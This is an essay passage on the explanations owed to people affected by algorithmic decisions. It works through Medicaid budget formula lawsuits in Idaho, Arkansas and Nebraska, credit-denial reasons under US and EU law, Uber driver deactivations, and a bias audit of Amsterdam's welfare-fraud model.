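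Judge B. Lynn Winmill nevertheless rejected the notice because it did not explain why a participant's budget had fallen, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2015. The Idaho claimants relied mainly on due process, the constitutional rule that government may not take a person's property without a fair procedure. In US courts, benefits that a person already receives count as property, so a notice of a reduction must give enough detail for the person to prepare a challenge.

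The sheet explained the size of this year's budget, but the claimant needed to know why it differed from last year's. Suppose last year's sheet added $9,000 because she needed "total support" with toileting, and this year's adds $5,000 because she needs only "assistance". If she has kept both sheets, she can find the $4,000 difference, but not why the assessor changed the answer, which is what she has to dispute. The assessor may have watched her, misread a medical record or believed a mistaken remark by a carer. If the state had instead lowered the starting amount, the cut would not depend on her condition, and a doctor's letter about it would not help.

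The state's third attempt at a notice came closer. It had boxes for the assessor to tick if the participant's answers had changed, if the assessor had "observed or verified" the change, or if there was some other reason. Winmill thought this would work when an assessor had personally seen that someone could now dress more easily. But assessors often relied on documents or other people's accounts, and they could tick the "observed or verified" box without writing anything about the source. Winmill rejected this notice too, and suggested a separate box for verified changes with a compulsory explanation.

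By this standard, a usable reason has to let people trace a changed input to the evidence behind it. A method like SHAP cannot do this, however accurately it explains the model, because that evidence is outside the model.

### What the formula and its data revealed

According to Eppink, the court ordered Idaho to disclose the formula within a couple of weeks of the lawsuit. The claimants' lawyers then hired experts to examine it and questioned the officials who had built it. They learned that the state had started with 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010 and lost most of them along the way:

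| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Collected | 3,512 |
| Thrown out as plainly wrong | about 1,300 |
| Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems | 643 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Usable by the software | 733 |

Many other records were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that gave a participant's budget as $24 million. The state did not find out at the time why the software could not use 265 of the records it had loaded. A later analysis showed that they lacked essential assessment data. The formula therefore rested on about 21% of the original records. (The court's decision gives the share lost as 66%, which does not match its own counts.)

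Idaho argued that the 733 remaining records were enough. They could have represented a few thousand people quite well if the other records had been lost at random, but the state's own analyst had found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, apparently because record-keeping there had changed. Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others still unknown.

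State employees estimated that the formula gave inadequate budgets to up to 10% or 15% of participants (360 to 540 of about 3,600 people). The state replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. That average did not help the people whose budgets were too small, and the state had never checked how many there were. The state also knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had not. A programme manager testified that the department had always intended to test the formula, but stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit was under way.

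Idaho had also abolished reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the formula's result. Reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, which suggests that the formula often set budgets too low for people who requested a review, and that the state had removed a working way to correct its errors. The share of all budgets that were too low may have been smaller, because people with inadequate budgets were presumably the most likely to ask for a review.

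Some of this evidence did not depend on seeing the formula. The 62% is a count of outcomes, and the 10% to 15% came from the state's staff. Disclosure revealed the reasons for the failures, such as the lost records and the underrepresented region, and flaws that Eppink's experts found in the formula's statistical structure. It also changed what the state could do next, because if Idaho had lost only on its notices, it could have written a clearer letter and made the same cuts.

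### What the court ordered

In March 2016, Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property and so violated due process. He did not decide how to repair it, because the two sides' experts disagreed. Instead, he gave the state 90 days to submit four plans:

- to improve the formula and test it regularly
- to let participants see the scored assessment and use it in an appeal
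- to define "health and safety", the grounds on which the state could raise a budget
- to find a suitable representative for every participant before confirming a cut

The plan for the scored assessment addressed a problem that disclosing the formula would not have solved. A participant who knew the formula could still be unable to prove that one of the numbers in it was wrong. Assessors used a booklet with about 13 pages of everyday tasks and four pages on behaviour. They scored each page and copied the totals by hand onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and their answers, but they could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The booklet's publisher feared that copies would hurt sales and let people rehearse their answers.

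Winmill weighed the publisher's concerns against the importance of the benefits and the risk of error, and ruled for the participants. He suggested giving each person only the pages they needed and using a court order to prevent wider copying.

The people who decided appeals also had to explain their decisions. Two programme managers decided whether someone needed more money for health and safety. They had no written definition to follow, and the state told participants that it had refused an increase but not why. Replacing the formula with such managers' judgement would still have left participants without an explanation.

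In June 2016, *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (Winmill, 2016) approved a settlement that gave participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the budget method and its data. These could be altered only to protect people's identities or legally privileged material.

### A secret manual and a long delay

Idaho later considered another assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale, whose publisher did not allow benefit recipients to see the user's manual. The state asked the court to let it withhold the manual from participants, but Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused in 2023. *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (Lutz, 2023) reports that the state had to either disclose the manual to people who asked for it in budget appeals or find another assessment. The ACLU of Idaho quotes Dale as writing that a total ban "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process".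 The argument for secrecy was especially weak because the publisher was selling the manual on its public website, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho notes in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*.

Idaho asked the court to reconsider, and the court confirmed its decision about a year later, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who works with both sides, to speed up the replacement of the formula. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* states that Idaho has yet to introduce a fair new system. In June 2026, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* still described special budgets used under the court's injunction while the state prepared a replacement.

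Ten years after the ruling, disclosure had helped to stop a bad formula but had not led to a good replacement. Some of the other orders have had practical effects. The same page offers participants a form for requesting their full assessment booklet, a definition of health and safety, and help from a trained representative.

### What it took to use the disclosure

Few participants could have used the formula themselves. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. A programme manager said the department did not expect participants to read notices on their own, and relied on guardians and planning teams to help. But almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the department did not pay anyone specifically for helping with an appeal, which could take many hours.

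In practice, it was statisticians and lawyers who read the formula. When Eppink questioned officials under oath about how they got from an assessment to a dollar figure, each said somebody else knew, "pointing around in a circle". Someone with a $30,000 care budget could not have paid for work like this. Eppink estimated that testing the formula cost about $50,000, and the court later awarded the claimants' lawyers about $400,000 in fees, including for their investigation of it.

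A class action made the expense worthwhile. Sixteen people sued on behalf of all the participants, so one investigation of the formula could help thousands of people. In separate appeals, each participant would have had to prove the same faults to hearing officers who had no power to change a budget.

The judge's power to stop the cuts mattered just as much. Boise State Public Radio's *Judge Halts Idaho Medicaid Cuts After ACLU Lawsuit* (2014) reports that Winmill restored about $16 million in assistance and let the case proceed as a class action. This was two years before he ruled on the formula. Participants got the money back because the state had failed to explain its cuts, so the benefit came from the duty to explain rather than from an explanation. It also spared them from living without care while the experts worked.

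### Coding errors in Arkansas

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled and older people received. Until then, nurses had used their own judgement. The algorithm came from interRAI, an international network of researchers that designs care assessments, and it sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. The new system cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32.

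Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the cuts. When they questioned the state's experts, they discovered that the software misapplied interRAI's algorithm. The vendor had used a version that left out diabetes-related problems. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people and, in most cases, reduced their hours.

A letter explaining one person's result would probably not have exposed either mistake. If the software ignored someone's diabetes, an accurate list of the factors behind her hours would have left it out. To notice the omission, she would have needed to compare the software with the intended algorithm. The state's experts knew the intended algorithm but did not find the errors until the lawyers questioned them.

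Arkansas lost the case over a different kind of notice from the faulty one in Idaho, which was a letter to one person about her own budget. State law required the Arkansas department to give the public proper notice before it adopted a new rule, so that people could comment. In May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had not done so when it replaced the nurses' judgement with the algorithm, and he blocked the algorithm's use.

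If Arkansas had only had to correct the coding errors, it could have kept the algorithm. Dobbs might have gained some hours, but people without diabetes or cerebral palsy would have gained nothing. The ruling on public notice struck down the whole method, but a state that loses for this reason can give proper notice and adopt the same method again. Exposing the coding errors was still useful, even though it did not decide the case, because any later version could avoid them.

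### A budget level that had "not changed"

Kevin De Liban, who led the Arkansas challenge, now runs TechTonic Justice, one of the groups behind a similar case in Nebraska. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026) announced the case in May. In July 2025, Nebraska started using interRAI assessments for people with developmental disabilities. The assessment produces an index of how much support a person is likely to need, where 1.0 is average, and the state uses it to assign the person to a funding tier.

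Nicholas Bessey had received a high level of support for 14 years. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026) alleges that the state sent his sister and guardian a notice that his new level was "Intermediate". The notice gave no dollar amount and also stated that his level "has been redetermined and has not changed". But his yearly budget had fallen 35%, from about $194,000 to $126,437.

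At a hearing in January 2026, Bessey's family pointed out errors in his assessment, including in his medications, health conditions and need for help with meals. The state upheld the cut because Bessey had not shown that correcting any of these answers would affect his funding. In effect, it required a counterfactual explanation, which he could not produce without the formula. According to the petition, Nebraska's regulations and policy manual do not describe how answers determine funding tiers.

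Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* describes a father with the same problem, Curt Safranek, who listed 49 issues and errors in his son's assessment. His son's index was 1.23, 0.01 below the next tier. The state corrected several answers, but the index did not change. A statistician with the formula could have told Safranek before the hearing which of the 49, if any, would have changed the index.

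By the end of January 2026, Nebraska had closed 107 appeals without reversing any decisions. It upheld 61, and the other 46 were either dismissed by the state or withdrawn by the families. The record is slightly better than these figures suggest, because the state says it had adjusted some assessments before the hearing. By contrast, Idaho's reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. Some of the difference may be due to the scope of each review. Idaho's reviewers could raise a budget that the formula had set too low, while Safranek's impression was that Nebraska mainly checked whether it had followed its own process.

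One family did get a counterfactual. *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled* (Bamer, 2026) reports that Nancy Enstrom's daughter dropped to a lower tier. Enstrom said officials had told her that her daughter would be in the advanced tier if the daughter did not live at home. This was more useful than a list of scores because Enstrom could see that correcting an answer about her daughter's health might achieve nothing. She had to challenge the policy of counting a parent's unpaid care as a reason for less funding, and she is suing the state. The explanation also suggested moving her daughter out of the home, which nobody wanted. Another mother at the same meeting said the system encouraged parents to stop caring for their children at home, and estimated that a state institution would cost about four times as much.

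Two parents who work in mental health also examined the state's scoring and reported seven errors. They said officials had mistyped parts of interRAI's index chart when copying it, and that in one example the errors could move nearly $68,000 from a person who needed it to one who did not. The state promised to review their findings. If the parents are right, people outside the state government have again found mistakes that no claimant could have seen in an individual notice.

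Bessey's suit asks the court to stop Nebraska from using the assessment to set funding until the state adopts public rules. It also seeks to restore services the state has cut, while letting people whose funding rose keep the increase. The petition cites a state law that suspends the cut to Bessey's budget while the court considers the case. Other families had to act faster. Doug Straub cannot speak or walk, and his father had ten days to appeal if Doug was to keep his earlier funding during the appeal.

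### The case for a formula

States have a serious reason to use formulas, because people with the same needs should get the same support, whoever assesses them. Nebraska DHHS's *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) describes how the old system could favour some people over others. Nebraska used to repeat an assessment only if the participant's planning team asked for it. Families and care providers had a reason to ask when needs grew, but not when they shrank. Some of the old budgets may therefore have been too generous, so a cut is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

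The new assessment increased funding for some people and reduced it for others. Of 4,570 people reassessed by May 2026, 53% stayed in the same tier, 24% moved up and 17% moved down. Most of those who changed tiers moved by one. If the state returned to the old method, many people who had gained funding could lose it.

However, a formula guarantees only that the same answers lead to the same budget. Two assessors may still give different answers about the same person, and different versions of an assessment may produce different results. The Nebraska parents described a participant who was placed in the basic tier under the children's version and in the advanced tier under the adult version a year later, without any major change in health. The state has since written manuals for its assessors and requires a supervisor to check every assessment that would lower someone's funding. The supervisor's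 check may catch budgets that are too low, but not ones that are too high.

A formula can also treat people alike even though they differ in ways it does not measure, as Idaho's own estimates of inadequate budgets suggest. Human reviewers can make exceptions for these people, but if they rely only on their own judgement, they bring back the inconsistency the formula was meant to remove. Written standards and reasons for each exception, which Winmill required in Idaho, reduce both problems, and a state can still use a formula for the first calculation.

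Nebraska DHHS's *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation* (2026), published at the end of August, announced that the state would seek bids for an independent evaluation of its assessment. Tony Green, the official in charge, does not expect the results until spring 2027. At the September meeting, a member of the state's advisory committee asked whether Nebraska could halt reductions until then. Green refused because the state would have to keep paying for the increases without the savings from the cuts. In Idaho, a judge had ordered the state to keep paying while the experts examined its formula.

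## Explanations owed to people refused credit or removed from a platform

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders in the United States to tell applicants why they were turned down. The duty is the same whether a bank clerk or a machine-learning model makes the decision. Applicants therefore do not have to sue for an explanation, as Idaho's benefit claimants did.

Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) quotes the main requirements of Regulation B, which implements the Act. The stated reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The last requirement is in effect a legal duty to give faithful explanations.

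### From a refusal to a corrected file

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets applicants check the credit records behind a lender's reasons. If a credit bureau's report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the bureau, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. The applicant then has 60 days to ask the bureau for a free copy of the report. If she disputes an entry, the bureau must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is false or that it cannot verify.

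Dana's score sheet can show how a lender gets from a score to its stated reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods. The lender can look for the inputs on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose that applicants who just passed Dana's bank's cutoff of 600 had these average contributions:

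| Input | Dana | Applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | −16 | −8 | −8 |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | −30 | −16 | −14 |
| Years in current job | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Missed payments | −20 | +4 | −24 |
| Total | −56 | −20 | −36 |

Dana's debt repayments are the main reason for her refusal when she is compared with all applicants (the first column of numbers), but her missed payment is the main reason when she is compared with those who only just passed (the last column). Both rankings accurately reflect the model, and the bank may use either. The choice hardly matters if the bank sends her all three negative factors, but if it sends only one, she might never hear about the missed payment.

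Say the bank lists all three. Dana orders her credit report and finds that the missed payment was on a card belonging to another woman with the same name. She sends the bureau proof, and it deletes the entry. Her score rises by 40 points to 604, so she would now qualify.

However, the bank does not have to reopen her application, and she may need to apply again. She could not have known beforehand that the correction would be enough, because the notice did not show how many points the entry had taken off her score. If her original score had been 550, the same correction would have raised it to 590, and the bank would still have refused her.

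Some states are adding a right to human review. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado has adopted rules on when a company can decline a request for human review. The rules cover automated decisions about existing loans as well as new ones.

### How often a correction changes the score

For a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review their credit reports from the three national bureaus with a trained helper and dispute any errors that might affect their scores.

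| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found a possible error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 5% |

Only about a quarter of the people whose reports changed moved to a tier where a lender would probably offer better terms. Still, 5% of borrowers in the United States is millions of people.

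More recent figures are higher but less reliable. When Consumer Reports and the advocacy group WorkMoney asked volunteers to check their credit reports in 2024, 44% found at least one error and 27% found one that could hurt their finances. People who already suspected a mistake may have been more likely to volunteer, and the project did not confirm the errors through disputes.

The Commission's participants found their errors by reading whole reports, without a lender's reasons, so the free report alone can be enough to find many errors. A stated reason helps someone decide which part of a long file to check first and gives her a motive to check it at all. This may matter more to an applicant who has no trained helper, but neither project compared people who were given reasons with people who weren't.

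### Finding the right reasons in a complex model

If Dana's bank uses a model with hundreds of decision trees, it needs a post-hoc method to find the principal reasons for a refusal. In 2022, the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested commercial and open-source tools on lending models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably identified inputs that had influenced a refusal, even in complex models, but no tool did best on every test. How a lender chose and applied the tool also mattered.

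Lenders can meet the duty to explain a refusal even when they use a complex model. But a refusal may not have one correct list of reasons, because retraining the model can change which input ranks first, as Caraker and colleagues showed.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, used to offer guidance on credit refusals based on complex algorithms, including a circular in 2022. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), the CFPB said that lenders could not follow the common practice of choosing reasons from the checklist on its sample form if those reasons did not specifically and accurately give the principal reasons for the refusal.

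A lender's model might refuse someone credit because of where she shops. If the lender chose "insufficient income" from a standard list of reasons, the explanation would be false, and she could waste months trying to earn more.

The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which explains how lawyers can still use them in court.

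The duty to state reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes the agency made to the regulation in 2026, which concern discrimination, discouraging applicants and special lending programmes, not the statement of reasons.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) says that the CFPB issued a new circular, 2026-03, on 5 May 2026. This is doubtful, because the description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. Liput, who runs a company that sells fraud-prevention tools to lenders, may have confused the two. Either way, a lender that cannot explain its model is not exempt from Regulation B.

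### A ten-euro phone contract in Vienna

The main European case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman known as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and CK asked that company how it had reached its result.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a company that had assessed a woman's credit sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that heard her case, this information suggested that she had very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford a contract.

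The mismatch showed that the explanation was flawed, but not what had gone wrong in the assessment. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least her own data, the value given to each factor, the ranges of data that received the same value, and the mathematical formula. The expert added that the company should also supply scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

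The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Scholars had argued for years about whether this was a right to an explanation, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it was.

A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do this even if the system is complex. Sending only a formula or a list of every step in the calculation is not enough, because most people could not understand either one.

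The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The expert's examples of her data were date of birth, address and sex. How useful an explanation based on these would be depends largely on her purpose. If the company told her that she would have passed at another address, she probably wouldn't move house to get a phone contract. But she could argue that her address is poor evidence of whether she can pay €10 a month, or show that the company had the wrong one.

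Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance.

Under this arrangement, it is largely up to the regulator or judge to check whether an explanation is faithful. In Idaho, the claimants' own statisticians used the formula to find faults that no letter would have revealed. CK may get a clear account of how the company used her data but still be unable to recalculate her score. Someone with access to the formula would have to do that for her, and an authority with thousands of complaints may not do it often.

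The ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court decided, in October 2019, that the company owed CK an explanation. The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so it sent the case back to Vienna without deciding whether the refusal was wrong.

### Which European rights apply now

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on automated processing. A lender might therefore avoid them by having an employee make the final decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

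The revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further, because it applies whenever a credit assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view, and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026, through national law.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for | Status in December 2026 |
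|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated, with significant effects | How the company actually used her data to reach the result | In force since 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation, a chance to respond and a human review | Applies since 20 November |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on certain high-risk AI systems, including credit scoring | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Of doubtful use until December 2027 |

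The third right, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, with a general starting date of August 2026. But it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the amendment seems to have postponed the classification rules too.

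The delay probably matters little to borrowers. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR and the directive cover most credit decisions. The delay matters more to job applicants, because the directive does not protect them and an employer may use AI as only one part of its decision.

Nobody yet knows how much detail courts will demand under the directive. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, which makes the GDPR an important guide to what an explanation must contain. If courts agree, a lender could not comply by sending consumers its code.

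### Uber drivers who lost their accounts

Losing a platform account can harm someone more than being refused a loan, because the account may be their main source of income. In several cases in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, Uber drivers asked for their data and for an explanation of automated decisions about them. Some had lost their accounts after Uber's systems flagged them for suspected fraud.

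A district court mostly rejected the claims about these dismissals in 2021, accepting that Uber's employees had made the decisions. In April 2023, an appeal court disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees had played much more than a symbolic role, and ordered the company to explain the decisions. In October 2023, the district court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for not giving two of the drivers the required information.

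The drivers had won a right to an explanation and a way to make Uber pay if it withheld one. The orders did not establish that the fraud accusations were false or restore the drivers' accounts. A driver would still have to use the explanation to dispute the accusation, and a driver who had waited years for it may have found other work.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a later and much larger fine, which arose from complaints by 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet made a final decision.

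The authority found two violations. Uber had made fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits, and it had not told drivers enough about them. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

The fine does not count as a success for explanations. The drivers complained because they had lost their accounts, which they could see without knowing how the software worked. One fine covers both violations, so its size does not show how much the missing information mattered. The money also goes to the state, not to the drivers.

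Uber has stopped the violations, according to the board. This should help current drivers, but the improvement could come entirely from human review.

### When a true reason does not help

A company can meet its legal duty with an explanation that is true but of little use. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* calls technical explanations in this area a "regulatory fiction". Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make the objection precise in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

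One argument judges the refusal of Dana's application by the bank's own standards. The bank wants to lend to people whose probability of repaying is above some threshold, so the refusal is wrong if people with her true characteristics are in fact above it. A feature attribution shows her which features affected the model's estimate, but not whether the estimate is right.

Suppose an applicant receives a LIME explanation implying that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval. This seems absurd, and she may reasonably suspect a fault. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is correct, its conflict with the explanation shows only that the model is wrong about someone similar to her. The model could still be right about her, and most models make mistakes somewhere.

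Counterfactuals have the same limitation. A bank might refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical applicant aged 18. The law may require this because minors generally cannot take out loans, but the decision looks arbitrary when the applicants differ so little.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is proof that a record is false. If Dana proves that the missed payment was not hers, and the model approves her once it is removed from her record, the bank has to approve her or doubt its model.

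The second is important information that the model never considered. They give the example of a student accused of cheating who can show her professor earlier drafts of her essay. A driver accused of inventing a trip might similarly have messages from the passenger. An explanation could help by showing that the model didn't have those messages, but the driver has to supply them.

The third is disagreement between equally good models. The bank could train 100 models on the same data, all about equally accurate and differing only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. If 70 refuse Dana and 30 approve her, at least 30 of the models must be wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this share as a minimum probability that a decision is open to challenge, and want lenders to disclose it.

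The disagreement among the models shows that Dana's result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to look at her case again. It does not mean there is a 30% chance that her refusal was wrong. If people like her really are too risky, the 30 models that approved her are mistaken and the model that refused her was right. The disagreement is therefore weaker evidence than a false record.

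The objection is therefore right about attributions on their own, but the US system of reasons still has some use, because the stated reason only has to lead applicants to their records, which can show that the decision was wrong. The notice doesn't help an applicant whose records are all correct but who believes the model has misjudged her, because a true reason such as "high debt repayments" gives her nothing to dispute.

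### Correcting an error or qualifying next time

Freiesleben and colleagues separate contesting a decision from what researchers call recourse, which is advice on how to get a different decision later. Someone who contests a refusal believes that she would have repaid the loan. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the bank was right about her as she is now. Each of Dana's reasons can serve both purposes, but with different details:

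| Stated reason | To correct an error | To qualify next time |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | Which account, on what date, and who reported it | When the payment will stop counting |
| High debt repayments | Which debts the bank included | How low the repayments must be (27% of her income) |
| Low income | The figure the bank used and its source | How much more she must earn |

US notices have to provide little of this. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The free credit report supplies many of the details in the middle column, at least for records held by a bureau, but no similar document supplies those in the last column.

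Advice about the next application can also harm Dana if her file is wrong. If she is told to reduce her repayments to 27% of her income, she might spend a year paying off debts to make up for a missed payment that was never hers. A lender should therefore show her the data it used and ask whether they are correct before advising her.

If the data about a refused applicant are correct, good advice should make her more likely to repay, not just raise her score. Paying off a debt can do both. Moving to a different postcode might raise her score without making her more likely to repay, and the bank could reasonably change the model once many applicants did it.

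Dana could investigate both questions herself if the bank let her try other inputs and see the result. Freiesleben and colleagues propose this kind of access for a limited set of inputs. Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, similarly proposes letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. Dana might first remove the missed payment to learn whether a dispute is worth the effort, and then try different levels of debt. If changing only her postcode turned the refusal into an approval, she would learn that her postcode had affected the decision, which the bank might never have chosen to tell her.

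A limit on the number of attempts would make it harder to copy the model or find ways to trick it. Dana would then have to choose her questions well, and an adviser who had seen many refusals could help her. The adviser could also notice when the same input kept causing trouble for different people.

Advice on how to requalify is useless to a driver whom Uber has permanently removed, unless Uber lets that driver reapply. Tips on raising a rating are useful while the account is open, so Uber should send them with a warning before any suspension. A driver accused of fraud needs to know which trips are disputed, see the evidence and have the case reviewed by someone who can reopen the account.

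## Auditing public risk scores for discrimination

An auditor with many decisions can compare outcomes between groups, and may then learn why they differ by examining the model. A woman can't tell from an explanation of her own score whether the model treats women worse than men.

Suppose that women who apply to Dana's bank score nine points lower than men on average. The score is a sum of contributions, so the auditor can divide the gap between the inputs:

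| Input | Women compared with men, on average | Effect on women's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | £5,000 lower | −10 |
| Years in current job | 1 year fewer | −5 |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | 2 percentage points lower | +4 |
| Missed payments | 0.05 fewer | +2 |

The auditor could have found the nine-point gap from a list of scores, but the table also shows that income and time in the current job cause it, so she knows what to check next. If the bank's records show that women who recently changed jobs repay as reliably as other borrowers, the bank is lowering their scores without good reason.

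### Two measures that disagree in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's city government built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for closer review. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that an investigator could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, but a flag did not mean the application was refused.

Smart Check was an interpretable additive model, of the same kind as the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues examined. It had 15 inputs and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Its entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists information about housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The model had no input for sex, nationality or ethnic background, though its designers knew that other inputs could be proxies for them.

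These are the figures for the first version of the model, as shares of all applicants in each group:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the share of flags that were wrong:

Dutch: 13.70 ÷ 34.58 = 39.6%

Non-Dutch: 17.68 ÷ 53.04 = 33.3%

Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. From the same counts, a critic of the model could cite the first comparison and a defender the second.

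A third measure, the false positive rate, is the share of people who did not need investigating whom the model flagged anyway. It was 25.86% for Dutch applicants and 43.88% for non-Dutch ones. Dividing the 13.70 wrongly flagged people per 100 Dutch applicants by 0.2586 gives about 53 who did not need investigating. The same calculation gives about 40 per 100 non-Dutch applicants. By the city's own judgement, 47 in 100 Dutch applications and 60 in 100 non-Dutch ones therefore deserved investigation. The measures give different results because the model flagged non-Dutch people more readily, but the city also wanted to investigate a larger share of that group.

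The difference may not be real. The city admitted that its staff had to use subjective judgement when they labelled an application as worth investigating, and staff who were more suspicious of foreigners would have produced the same figures.

No imperfect model can close every gap when the groups differ in this way, though Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it writes that reducing the gap on one measure always increases it on another. Suppose the city had flagged 40 in every 100 people in each group, 14 of them wrongly. The share of people flagged, the share wrongly flagged and the share of flags that were wrong would all be the same for both groups. But the city would have wrongly flagged 26% of the Dutch people who needed no investigation (14 of 53) and 35% of the non-Dutch people who needed none (14 of 40).

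Someone therefore has to choose a measure. Amsterdam chose the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged, because an undeserved investigation is a burden and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, because it considered this a measure of efficiency more than of harm. The choice depended on the city's values, and being able to read the model would not have settled it.

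### A correction that did not last

The city found that, on its chosen measure, the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The human screening that the model was meant to replace had a different bias. Caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men and, if anything, wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

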